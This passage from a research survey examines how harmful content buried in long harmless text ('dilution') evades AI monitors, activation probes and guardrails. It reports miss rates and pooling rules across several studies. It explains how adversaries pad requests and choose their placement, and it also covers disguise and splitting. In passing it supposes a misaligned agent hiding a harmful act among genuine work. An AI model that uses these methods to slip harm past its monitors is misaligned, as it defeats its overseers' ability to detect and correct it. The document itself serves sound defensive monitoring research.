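# Dilution: how well AI monitors and human reviewers find harmful content buried in harmless material

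## What dilution is and why length can hide harm

Dilution means adding harmless material around harmful content, without changing that content, so that a monitor or a human reviewer is less likely to detect it. A monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads an AI system's inputs, reasoning and actions and flags anything harmful. Monitors now have to read much more text than they used to. Google's Gemini models accept prompts of about a million tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), or some 750,000 English words. A coding agent that works for hours can leave a transcript (the full record of its messages, tool calls and results) of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The harmful content in such a prompt or transcript may be a single line.

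Dilution means adding harmless text while the amount of harmful text stays fixed. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested its effect by putting a fixed number of harmful sentences into a prompt, adding more and more harmless ones, and checking whether a language model could still pick out the harmful ones. They chose not to vary the share of harmful text directly, because that share also falls when harmful text is removed, which isn't dilution. They also gave the model the same sentences one at a time. This baseline shows which sentences the model misses even on their own, so that those misses aren't attributed to length.

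A malicious user might dilute on purpose by placing a harmful request inside a long, ordinary document. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built their monitors at Google DeepMind with such users in mind, because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not a robust enough defense. A misaligned agent, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could surround one harmful act with a great deal of real work. Dilution can also happen by accident. An agent fixing a bug may open dozens of files and run the tests repeatedly, and if it deletes something it should have left alone, that one command is as diluted as a planned one would be. For the designer of a monitor, intent mostly affects how to test. Ordinary long transcripts are a fair sample of accidents, but an adversary can choose the length and position that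 best hide the harm.

### Disguise and splitting

Dilution is easy to confuse with disguise and splitting, which also make harm harder to detect. Disguise changes the harmful content itself, for example through coded language, so a monitor may fail to recognise it even without any surrounding text. Splitting breaks a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally distinguishes direct harm from split tasks. It treats an agent's session as a sequence of messages. In direct harm, at least one message realises a harmful aim by itself, and a monitor needs no context to see it. In a split task, the messages realise the aim together, but no single message does. The probability of a harmful aim is close to zero given only the latest message, but approaches one given all the earlier messages as well. Dilution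 belongs with direct harm because the harmful passage is complete in one place, although the surrounding material makes it harder to find.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified disguise and splitting as two separate classes of attack on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that block dangerous exchanges with its Claude models. They countered both by giving the classifier more context, so that it reads the model's reply together with the request that led to it. Testers then found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. More context is the wrong defence against dilution, or at least one with a drawback, because a designer who widens the monitor's view to catch split tasks also gives it more harmless text to read around any direct harm.

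The categories can overlap. Pramod and colleagues combined splitting with dilution in one part of their benchmark. They took split tasks and inserted an unrelated harmless request into about half of the gaps between the harmful steps, so that a monitor could no longer rely on those steps being adjacent.

A reviewer can tell the cases apart by giving the monitor the suspect passage alone. If the monitor flags it but missed it in the full record, the surrounding text caused the miss. If the monitor still misses a passage that an informed person would flag, the passage is disguised or the monitor is weak. If an informed person wouldn't object to any single passage but the passages are harmful together, the task was split across them.

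### Recall, false alarms and thresholds

Most monitors produce a score and flag a case when the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

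Someone has to deal with the flags, which limits how low the threshold can go. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. They note that earlier work on AI control, a field that assumes the AI model may be working against its overseers, let reviewers audit only 2%. A commercial product has to be stricter still. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a month of real traffic.

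Prevalence, the share of cases that are harmful, affects how many of a monitor's flags are correct. If a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 99% of its flags are correct on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, which may still be a higher rate than in real traffic, a million cases contain 100 harmful ones. The same monitor then flags 90 of them along with 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. This is why Pramod and colleagues fix the false-positive rate and avoid summary measures that depend on the mix of cases in the benchmark.

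Prevalence also has a meaning inside a single case, as the share of its material that is harmful, and this is the quantity that dilution lowers. A passage of 100 harmful tokens makes up 10% of a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.01% of a text of a million. (People who rarely meet a target tend to raise their own threshold without noticing; a classifier's threshold stays where its designer put it.)

When a monitor misses harm, the threshold or the scores may be at fault. Moving the threshold can recover the missed cases if harmful cases still score higher than harmless ones, but no threshold helps if the scores overlap completely. The usual measure of how well scores separate the two groups is the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

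One of the monitors Pramod and colleagues tested was a language model that rated the malicious intent of the whole conversation so far. It reached an AUC of 0.96 on split tasks but only 0.52, close to chance, on prompt injection, where the malicious instruction reaches the agent inside an email or some other tool result. The harmless transcripts in that test also contained the malicious instruction, but the agent had refused to follow it. The monitor reacted to the instruction in both groups, and it gave so many harmless transcripts the top score that even the strictest threshold flagged 63% of them. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask about the agent's latest action, the AUC rose to 0.985.

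Length had nothing to do with that failure, but the same question applies to any loss from dilution. Extra text might shift all scores by a similar amount, which a new threshold can correct, or it might erase the difference in scores between harmful and harmless cases.

### From many scores to one verdict

A monitor usually produces many scores for a long text and needs a rule for pooling them, which means combining them into one. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. A probe can score every token separately, and Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of pooling those scores. The numbers below come from toy models, which assume that scores don't change as the text grows. Real monitors behave less simply, and the differences sometimes help them detect harm.

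Suppose a monitor averages the scores of all the tokens in a text and flags the text if the average reaches 0.5. If 100 harmful tokens score 0.9 each and every harmless token scores 0.05, the harmful passage alone gets 0.9. Adding only 89 harmless tokens, perhaps four sentences, brings the average below the threshold, and the monitor misses the passage. In a text of 1,000 tokens the average is (100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.05) / 1,000, or 0.135, and in a text of a million tokens it is 0.0501.

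At 1,000 tokens, the right threshold would still solve this problem. Harmless texts average 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 would comfortably separate them from the harmful text. At a million tokens, the gap is less than 0.0001, and harmless texts surely differ from one another by more than that. A harmless text that averaged 0.051 would score higher than the harmful one. Averaging therefore eventually loses the information needed to tell them apart. This also happened in Kramár and colleagues' tests, where a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts.

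#### Softmax weighting

One improvement is to give the telling tokens more weight, as softmax weighting does. It assigns each token a relevance score s and a weight of e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all tokens. The weights add up to 1, so each added token reduces the weight of the others. If one token scores 5 above n others that all have the same score, its weight is e^5 / (e^5 + n). Since e^5 is about 148, the token gets half the total weight against 148 others, 12.9% against 1,000, and 0.015% against a million.

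The token's lead has to grow with ln n, the natural logarithm of the number of competitors, for its weight to stay the same. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives this requirement and shows that holding half the total weight takes a lead of about ln n, which is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million. Each doubling of the text adds only about 0.7 to the required lead, and a model could well learn to produce that increase, at least for text lengths that occur in its training.

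Nearly every large language model also uses this formula in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. Attention consists of many small units called heads, and each head normally uses softmax to set its weights. A language model that reads a whole transcript in one go therefore pools this way many times.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention weights must eventually spread out as inputs get longer. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds a fixed limit δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ / n, where n is the number of tokens, and this ceiling falls towards zero as n grows. They also showed that standard transformer models with a finite vocabulary have such a limit. In a small demonstration, they trained a single attention head to find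 the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384.

How soon this happens depends on δ, so they measured it. They fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two of Google's small Gemma models and found an average gap of 5.7 per head in one and 5.8 in the other, close to the lead of 5 in the toy example. Individual heads varied widely. The largest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, and a token with that lead over a million others would still hold about 72% of the weight. One head in the larger model reached 32.7, enough for the top token to keep nearly all the weight among a million others. These figures overstate the top token's lead over a typical token, since they compare it with the lowest one. The theorem guarantees failure at some length, but for the sharpest heads that length may be far beyond anything a monitor will read.

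A small attention weight also doesn't necessarily mean the information is lost. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a model can represent irrelevant tokens in directions that the layer then filters out. The model's normalisation step can then scale up the faint signal left from the relevant token. This works as long as only a limited number of tokens compete as relevant. Filler that has nothing in common with the target should therefore do less damage than filler that resembles it.

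In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured attention weakening in a small language model they had trained to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. On one standard set of questions, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000 documents, or around a million tokens. At the layer where the model selects its answer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total size of that output shrank by only about a third, so the layer was still passing on a strong signal, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents.

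They then tried the remedy that follows from the arithmetic, which is to multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. Accuracy at 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to roughly 17%, which is good evidence that the mechanism is real. The remedy was only partial, however, as the relevant document still received about 2% of the attention at that layer. A more radical option is to replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a family of functions that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so attention can stay concentrated on the same few tokens however long the text becomes.

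#### Taking the maximum

The third rule uses only the highest score. In the toy example, the text then scores 0.9 whether it has 100 tokens or a million. Kramár and colleagues adopted a version of this rule for some of their probes because it "prevents dilution of the signal".

Checking a text piece by piece produces more false alarms as the text gets longer. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless piece with probability a, and the pieces are independent, then it wrongly flags a harmless text of n pieces with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n. Even if a is only 0.1%, the monitor wrongly flags a text of 1,000 pieces 63% of the time. To keep the rate for a text of that length at the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for real traffic, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in two million.

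The designer can raise the threshold to get there, but then dilution returns as a drop in recall on longer texts. Suppose that the scores of harmless pieces follow a bell curve, and that a harmful piece scores on average four standard deviations higher, with the same spread. For a text of one piece, a threshold that allows 0.05% false alarms catches the harmful piece 76% of the time. To keep the same overall false alarm rate for a text of 1,000 pieces, the threshold has to rise so far that recall drops to 19%. The harmful piece scores the same as before, but the threshold now has to be high enough that even the highest of a thousand harmless scores rarely crosses it.

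Gollapudi and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared their model with a conventional search system, which scores each document separately and returns the best match, so attention never has to spread over the whole collection. On one set of questions, the search system's accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2% as the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents. Most of the language model's drop in accuracy on those questions would therefore probably have happened without any attention problem, because a larger collection contains more documents that could score higher than the right one. On another set of questions, the search system's accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%, so the number of documents isn't the only factor. The researchers had also filled their collections with documents that resembled the right answers. A monitor's task may be easier if the harmful act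 has high salience, meaning that it stands out strongly from what surrounds it.

Monitors can also reduce false alarms by requiring more than one suspicious token. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that a single token with an unusually high score could get a whole exchange flagged, so in training they averaged their probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens. With the toy numbers, a harmless token that jumps to 0.9 among 15 others at 0.05 raises its window's average to only 0.10, while a harmful passage of 100 tokens fills whole windows, which still average 0.9. But averaging can miss harm shorter than the window. Five harmful tokens among 11 harmless ones are diluted to an average of 0.32, which is below the threshold.

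The 63% figure assumes that the pieces are independent, but in real text they are not. Neighbouring passages share a topic and vocabulary, so false alarms tend to cluster. If the pieces of a text always triggered false alarms together or not at all, a text of 1,000 pieces would have the same 0.1% false-alarm rate as a single piece. Real texts fall between these two figures, and the rate varies with the subject. A long discussion of legitimate security work can trigger a monitor repeatedly, while a cookbook of the same length may never trigger it. The designer therefore cannot calculate the false-positive rate for long texts from the rate for short ones alone, and has to measure it on long harmless texts of the kind the monitor will read.

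## Toxic sentences in long mixed text

Pooling explains how added text can hide harm, but we need experiments to measure how much real language models miss. In October 2025, Ghorbanpour and Fraser published the study that isolates dilution most cleanly. They used three public datasets of short posts, mostly tweets and Wikipedia comments of about 30 tokens each. One covers hate speech, meaning abuse that targets a group or someone for belonging to it. The others cover offensive language and toxicity, meaning rude or hostile text likely to make people leave a conversation.

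For each prompt, the researchers mixed randomly chosen harmful and harmless sentences, numbered them, and asked a language model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They tested three models that anyone can download: Mistral 7B, Meta's LLaMA-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. All three are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The main prompts ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences, and between 5% and 50% of the text was harmful. The researchers repeated each setting 128 times with new random sentences.

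### Sentences read one at a time

The table shows the baseline, in which the models judged every sentence separately. It gives recall and then the false-positive rate, both in percent. The false-positive rates follow from the recall and the share of flagged sentences that Ghorbanpour and Fraser report.

| Dataset | Harmful sentences | LLaMA-3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 38% | 89 / 60 | 71 / 31 | 90 / 58 |
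| Offensive language | 33% | 89 / 58 | 77 / 32 | 84 / 46 |
| Toxicity | 11% | 98 / 30 | 94 / 13 | 97 / 30 |

LLaMA-3 and Mistral missed few harmful sentences because they flagged so much, including a great many harmless sentences. LLaMA-3 flagged 71% of the hate speech dataset. Qwen2.5 flagged fewer sentences and missed more of the harmful ones. Some of these errors are probably disagreements over labels, since people also differ on what counts as offensive.

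### Adding harmless sentences

To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser put between 10 and 100 harmful sentences in prompts of up to 200 sentences. Recall fell as the number of harmless sentences grew, for all three models and all three kinds of harm. Mistral's recall fell slightly less than Qwen2.5's as prompts got longer, but Qwen2.5 had higher recall in short prompts.

Precision, the share of flagged sentences that are harmful, also fell. Lower prevalence reduces precision even if the model classifies each sentence as before, so the drop in recall is more informative.

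They also kept the length fixed and varied the harmful share. Both recall and precision rose with the share, so a model was more likely to flag a harmful sentence if many of its neighbours were also harmful. Their headline result, that performance peaks when about a quarter of the text is harmful, is based on macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences. Between a share of 25% and 50%, the models continued to get better at finding harm but got worse at recognising harmless sentences, so the average levelled off or fell. The models' ability to find harm did not peak at a quarter, and was weakest when harm was sparse.

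### The right number of flags, partly on the wrong sentences

In the long prompts, the share of sentences that the models flagged was close to the share that was actually harmful, a large change from the baseline. For example, suppose 10 of a prompt's 200 sentences are hateful. Given the sentences one at a time, LLaMA-3 would flag about 9 of the hateful ones and 114 of the harmless ones, based on the error rates in the table. Given them together, it would flag about 10 in total. But if only six of those 10 are hateful, the model has raised four false alarms and missed four hateful sentences. When the number of flags equals the number of harmful sentences, there are as many false alarms as misses, so the total can be accurate even if the model misclassifies many sentences.

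Longer context therefore partly corrected the overflagging but lowered recall. For hate speech and offensive language at shares of 5% to 10%, LLaMA-3 had a slightly higher macro-F1 when it read long prompts than when it read one sentence at a time. At shares of 25% or more, reading one sentence at a time was better. The correction may matter less for newer models, which overflag less to begin with. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on single posts from the social network Bluesky. The models caught 81% to 97% of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged at most 9% of the harmless ones.

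Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest why a model can estimate how many sentences are harmful without reliably identifying them. Seeing many sentences together may give it a better idea of the overall amount, but its attention may not be precise enough to pick out each one. The answer format may also contribute, since the baseline asked for a yes or no, whereas the long prompts asked for a list of numbers, which is harder for models to produce. In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2024), LLaMA-3 8B reached an accuracy of 73.3% when it labelled each text in a batch, but only 62.4% or 39.0%, depending on the version of the task, when it had to list the numbers of the texts that belonged to a category. The format could therefore explain some of the gap between the baseline and the long prompts, but it can't easily explain why recall kept falling as prompts grew, unless lists also become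 harder to produce from longer texts.

Another possibility is that the models became stricter about what they flagged. In an invented example, a model given a prompt of 20 sentences finds 8 of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 of the 10 harmless ones. In a prompt of 200, it finds only 5 of the 10 harmful sentences and wrongly flags 5 of the 190 harmless ones. Its recall drops from 80% to 50%, but its false-positive rate also drops, from 20% to under 3%. These numbers fit the reported pattern, and under the usual bell-curve assumption the model separates harmful from harmless sentences slightly better in the longer prompt. If so, a lower threshold for flagging would recover much of the lost recall. The study can't settle this because the models returned only a list of numbers, but a designer could check by asking the model to rate every sentence.

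### Position and explicitness

Ghorbanpour and Fraser also tested position by putting all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of 1,500-token prompts that were 25% harmful. The models generally found the most harm when it was in the first third and the least when it was in the last, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the datasets. The third containing the harmful sentences was about 75% harmful, and the pattern might be different for a single harmful sentence than for such a dense block.

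In long prompts, all three models found explicit harm more easily than implicit harm, which conveys hostility without openly abusive words. The difference also appeared when Qwen2.5 read offensive sentences one at a time, catching 87% of the explicit ones and 59% of the implicit ones. Much of the weakness on implicit harm is therefore a failure to recognise it even in isolation. Ghorbanpour and Fraser compared the two types at only one prompt length, so their results don't show whether dilution hides implicit harm faster.

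### Finding one fact in a long text

Retrieval tests offer some evidence on that point. In these tests, a model must answer a question about one fact (the needle) hidden in a long text (the haystack). Models have largely mastered the original version. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites a recall of only 27% for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and OpenAI's report of 100% for its later GPT-4.1, wherever the fact appeared in a million tokens. But the question in that version shares words with the hidden fact, so a model can succeed by matching words.

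Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on a harder version of the test. Chroma varied how closely the needles resembled the question and tried each needle at 8 text lengths and 11 positions. Accuracy declined as the text got longer, and it declined faster when the needle resembled the question less. The needle's position made no notable difference. The stronger models could answer even the difficult questions in short texts, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the decline. By analogy, implicit harm may be lost sooner than explicit harm as text accumulates, though this test didn't measure harm detection.

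Chroma also asked models 306 questions about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens. For comparison, it gave them only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens on average. All the models did better on the short version, including those that reasoned before answering. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often replied that the history didn't contain the answer. A monitor that overlooked harm in the same way would report that the transcript was harmless.

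Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble, because it sells retrieval tools, which shorten a model's input by selecting the relevant text. Length also isn't the only thing that changes when a chat history is included, since the history contains passages that only seem relevant. In the needle tests, adding even one distractor, a sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

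*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that such competition causes most of the loss in accuracy. It tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With neutral filler, four stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of these up to 32,000. Across 126,473 trials, the share of attention remaining on the relevant passage explained 35% to 58% of the variation in accuracy loss, while length explained 2% to 8%.

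The harmless sentences in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's prompts were easy to mistake for harmful ones. They came from the same datasets, and the models had wrongly flagged up to 60% of them when reading them alone. A toxic comment is probably harder to find among heated but acceptable comments than in a manual. But their prompts may have been easier than real threads because the sentences were unrelated. When Chroma shuffled the sentences in its haystacks, all 18 models did better than on the coherent originals.

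### Longer texts and dedicated safety models

A prompt of 6,000 tokens is short by 2026 standards, and a harmful share of 5% is high for something like an agent's transcript. But Ghorbanpour and Fraser extended the tests of harmful share to 30,000 tokens for Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and got similar results. The revised version of their paper, *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2025), replaced LLaMA-3 with LLaMA-3.1 and again found that sensitivity fell as inputs got longer.

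*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent replication on newer models. It tested 15 configurations of open guardrails, which are models trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. Each test hid one harmful text among Wikipedia passages and asked for a single verdict on the whole, so the models didn't have to list any numbers. Average recall fell from 76% to 25% as the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words.

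For comparison, Chen and colleagues filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful text. Recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmless material. But repetition gives a guardrail many chances to catch the same text, so this control may understate how much length alone lowers recall. They also tested six guardrails at the longer lengths with the harmless material hidden from the model's attention. Recall rose from 48% to 70%, which confirms that the guardrails could recognise many of the missed texts without the harmless material around them.

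Their results include false alarms, so they also help show whether a stricter threshold explains the drop in detection. At 256 words, a guardrail called PolyGuard caught 92% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 33% of harmless ones. At 32,768 words, it caught 50% and wrongly flagged 22%. If a stricter threshold alone had reduced false alarms to 22%, PolyGuard would still have caught about 86% of harmful texts, on the bell-curve assumption. Most of the drop therefore came from harmful and harmless texts becoming harder to tell apart, which a new threshold alone couldn't reverse.

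Neutral filler thus hurt performance far more here than in the retrieval tests of *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. A plausible reason is that a question specifies what the model should look for, while a guardrail has to check for many kinds of harm at once. Developers also train guardrails mostly on short texts. Surprisingly, filler on the same topic as the harmful text lowered recall by about 2 to 4 percentage points less than unrelated filler did. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to the topic. This doesn't contradict the evidence on distractors, because Wikipedia passages on a dangerous subject differ from hostile comments that stop just short of abuse.

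The pattern also held with filler other than English encyclopedia text. For six of the guardrails, recall dropped by 41 points with real chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Unlike in the earlier study, the guardrails found harm more easily at either end of the text than in the middle, and for user prompts this advantage grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 at about 16,000. Chroma found no position effect, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser found the end weakest, so a designer can't assume that a monitor will reliably catch harm in any part of a text without testing it.

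Some guardrails lost much less recall than others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest in the test with 20 billion parameters, fell from 84% to 69%. Meta's Llama Guard 4, the next largest with 12 billion, fell from 56% to 7%, while the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard still caught 74% of harmful texts at about 16,000 words. Size alone doesn't determine how well a guardrail handles dilution, and neither does its accuracy on short texts. WildGuard started at 86% recall, higher than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, and ended at 0.1%, partly because many of its outputs no longer contained a readable verdict.

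## An input classifier facing million-token prompts

The longest texts in the guardrail tests had 32,768 words, but Gemini accepts prompts more than 20 times as long. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published tests of monitors that handle prompts close to that limit. The monitors check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests that would help with a cyberattack. Such requests are hard to pick out because they resemble questions from people who defend computer systems. They also look somewhat like ordinary coding questions, which are far more common.

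### What a probe reads and why it is cheap

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, which represents the token in light of the text before it. A probe turns these activations into a score. Kramár and colleagues used the activations from a single layer, halfway through the model. Most of their probes pass each activation through a small neural network and pool the results over the whole prompt.

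The model already computes its activations to answer the user, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic, which stays small even at a million tokens. An attention probe, for example, can update its score as each token arrives and needs to store only two numbers per head. A language model monitor has to process the whole prompt again, which can double the computation if it is as capable as the model it monitors. Kramár and colleagues reported that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model monitor. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimated a saving of about a millionfold for probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

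### Building the long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. To test the probes on long prompts, they started from short harmful requests and had Gemini name GitHub repositories with related content. They kept the repositories whose licences allowed reuse and used the code to fill each prompt almost to its maximum length. They put the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

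They built harmless long prompts in much the same way from real users' coding questions, after removing personal information. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Since both groups consist almost entirely of code, a monitor can't tell them apart by length or the presence of code alone.

The match isn't perfect, though, because code related to a cyberattack request may look more suspicious than code related to an ordinary question, which would make the attacks easier to detect. The published miss rates also combine the three positions, so readers can't tell whether the classifier misses more attacks at one position than at the others.

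The test set was fairly small. Kramár and colleagues excluded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the training data. They probably used 231 long attacks, since the miss rates they report for nearly all their monitors correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231. They had 812 long harmless prompts.

They set each probe's threshold on short prompts by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic. But a threshold that suits short prompts may not suit long ones, and this affects several of the results.

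### Four pooling rules

In the formulas below, xⱼ is the activation of token j in a prompt of n tokens, and yⱼ is the small network's output for that token. The probe learns w, q and v, which are lists of numbers. A product such as w·xⱼ is the single number you get by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

The linear mean probe averages a score over all tokens:

(1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

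A 50-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up 1/18,000 of this average, so it has almost no effect on the score.

The attention probe computes a weighted average for each of several heads and adds them up:

Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) (vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

Here qₕ·yⱼ measures how relevant a token is to head h, and vₕ·yⱼ measures how strongly it points to an attack. The weights are a softmax of the relevance scores, so as the prompt grows, the request's tokens must outscore the others by a larger margin to keep the same share of the weight. To hold half the weight, the request's 50 tokens need a margin of 2.2 against 450 other tokens and 9.8 against 900,000. Training on short prompts doesn't require the probe to learn such a large margin.

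The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, keeps only the highest value for each head:

Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Harmless text after the request can't lower this score, but it can raise it. The heads can pick different tokens, so a high total may come from weak hints scattered across unrelated files. *More Is Never Less* (2026) describes the same trade-off in malware detection. If a detector adds up the values of a program's features, the harmless ones can cancel out the evidence from the malicious ones, but they can't if it takes the maximum.

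The fourth rule is the max of rolling means. McKenzie and colleagues first used it in a probe, taking plain averages over 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention and shortened the window to 10 tokens. For one head, the score is

maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) ]

where both sums run over only the 10 tokens that end at position t. Tokens compete for weight only within their window, so the length of the prompt doesn't affect the weights. Any request of at least 10 tokens fills a whole window, and a single odd token usually matters less than in MultiMax.

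Text that comes before a request can change the request's activations, and neither maximum rule prevents this. Text that comes after it leaves them unchanged, because Gemini processes the prompt from left to right. Any loss must therefore come from pooling when the request is at the start of the prompt, but when it is at the end, the code before it may also have changed how the model represents it.

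### Misses and false alarms at a million tokens

The table gives Kramár and colleagues' results for four probes and two language models. The language models received the whole prompt and an instruction to detect cyber misuse.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
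| Rolling-means attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe caught most short attacks but only 2 of the 231 long ones. It also flagged 4 of the 812 harmless prompts, so it could barely tell long attacks from harmless prompts. If the scores follow bell curves, attacks scored about 3.4 standard deviations higher than harmless prompts when the prompts were short, but only about 0.2 higher when they were long, which is too small a gap for any threshold to separate them well.

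The attention probe missed 203 of the 231 attacks and flagged none of the 812 harmless prompts. This is the opposite of the "overtriggering", or excess of false alarms, that Kramár and colleagues say its softmax weighting causes on long prompts. With a stricter set of thresholds, which they had used earlier in the project, the probe missed 92.21% of long attacks, again without a false alarm. Its scores retained some information, since at the first thresholds it caught 28 attacks without flagging anything harmless. A lower threshold would probably have caught more, though the published figures don't show how many.

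The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged most of the harmless prompts. Many of these false alarms were due to the threshold. With the stricter threshold, the probe flagged 23.40% of the harmless prompts and missed 0.87% of the attacks. On the bell-curve assumption, the two groups' scores were about 3.1 standard deviations apart, not far below the 3.6 for short prompts. The longer text had raised both groups' scores without erasing the difference between them. A 10-head version flagged 7.76% of harmless prompts at the original threshold. The number of heads may not explain the whole gap between the two versions, because results for this type of probe varied a lot between training runs.

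The selected rolling-means probe missed only 7 attacks and flagged only 10 harmless prompts. Because the test included so few attacks, the probe's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%. It missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, but this doesn't mean that added code makes attacks easier to find. The long prompts contained different requests, which were probably a little easier, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also did slightly better on the long prompts.

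At a false-alarm rate of 1.23%, the selected probe would flag 1,230 of every 100,000 long harmless prompts. The stricter threshold cuts that to about 370 but raises the share of long attacks missed from 3.03% to 9.96%.

The language models differed just as much. Flash Lite, the smallest, missed over half of the long attacks, while Flash and Pro showed no sign of dilution. This is surprising because even the best model in the guardrail tests lost 15 points of recall at a small fraction of this length. Flash is probably a much stronger model than those guardrails, and it was instructed to look for only one kind of harm. A request in plain English may also stand out more in program code than an insult does in a heated discussion.

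### Setting thresholds for long text

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that averaged harm scores over the prompt and seemed to miss padded harmful prompts because its threshold was too high. It still caught harmful prompts with two added harmless sentences, but only 81% of those with four, 30% with six and 6% with eight. The harmful prompts' average score had dropped from 7.86 to −3.8, but harmless prompts scored lower still, at about −23.7. The researchers lowered the threshold to −18, which kept false alarms at 1%, and the detector then caught every harmful prompt tested, with up to 256 added sentences.

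This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the detector would presumably also have flagged a long text made up only of the harmless sentences used as padding. Adding more text moves the average toward the score of the added sentences, which here was close to 0 and so well above the new threshold. A fairer test would set the threshold using harmless texts as long as the padded ones. The harmless long prompts from Kramár and colleagues would suit this, although the team used them only for testing.

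*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* also tried weighting each score according to how harmful it is, so that harmless sentences count for almost nothing. The total then stayed at 57, far above a threshold of 6, as the prompts grew. Even the longest prompts were much shorter than a million tokens.

### When a maximum works less well

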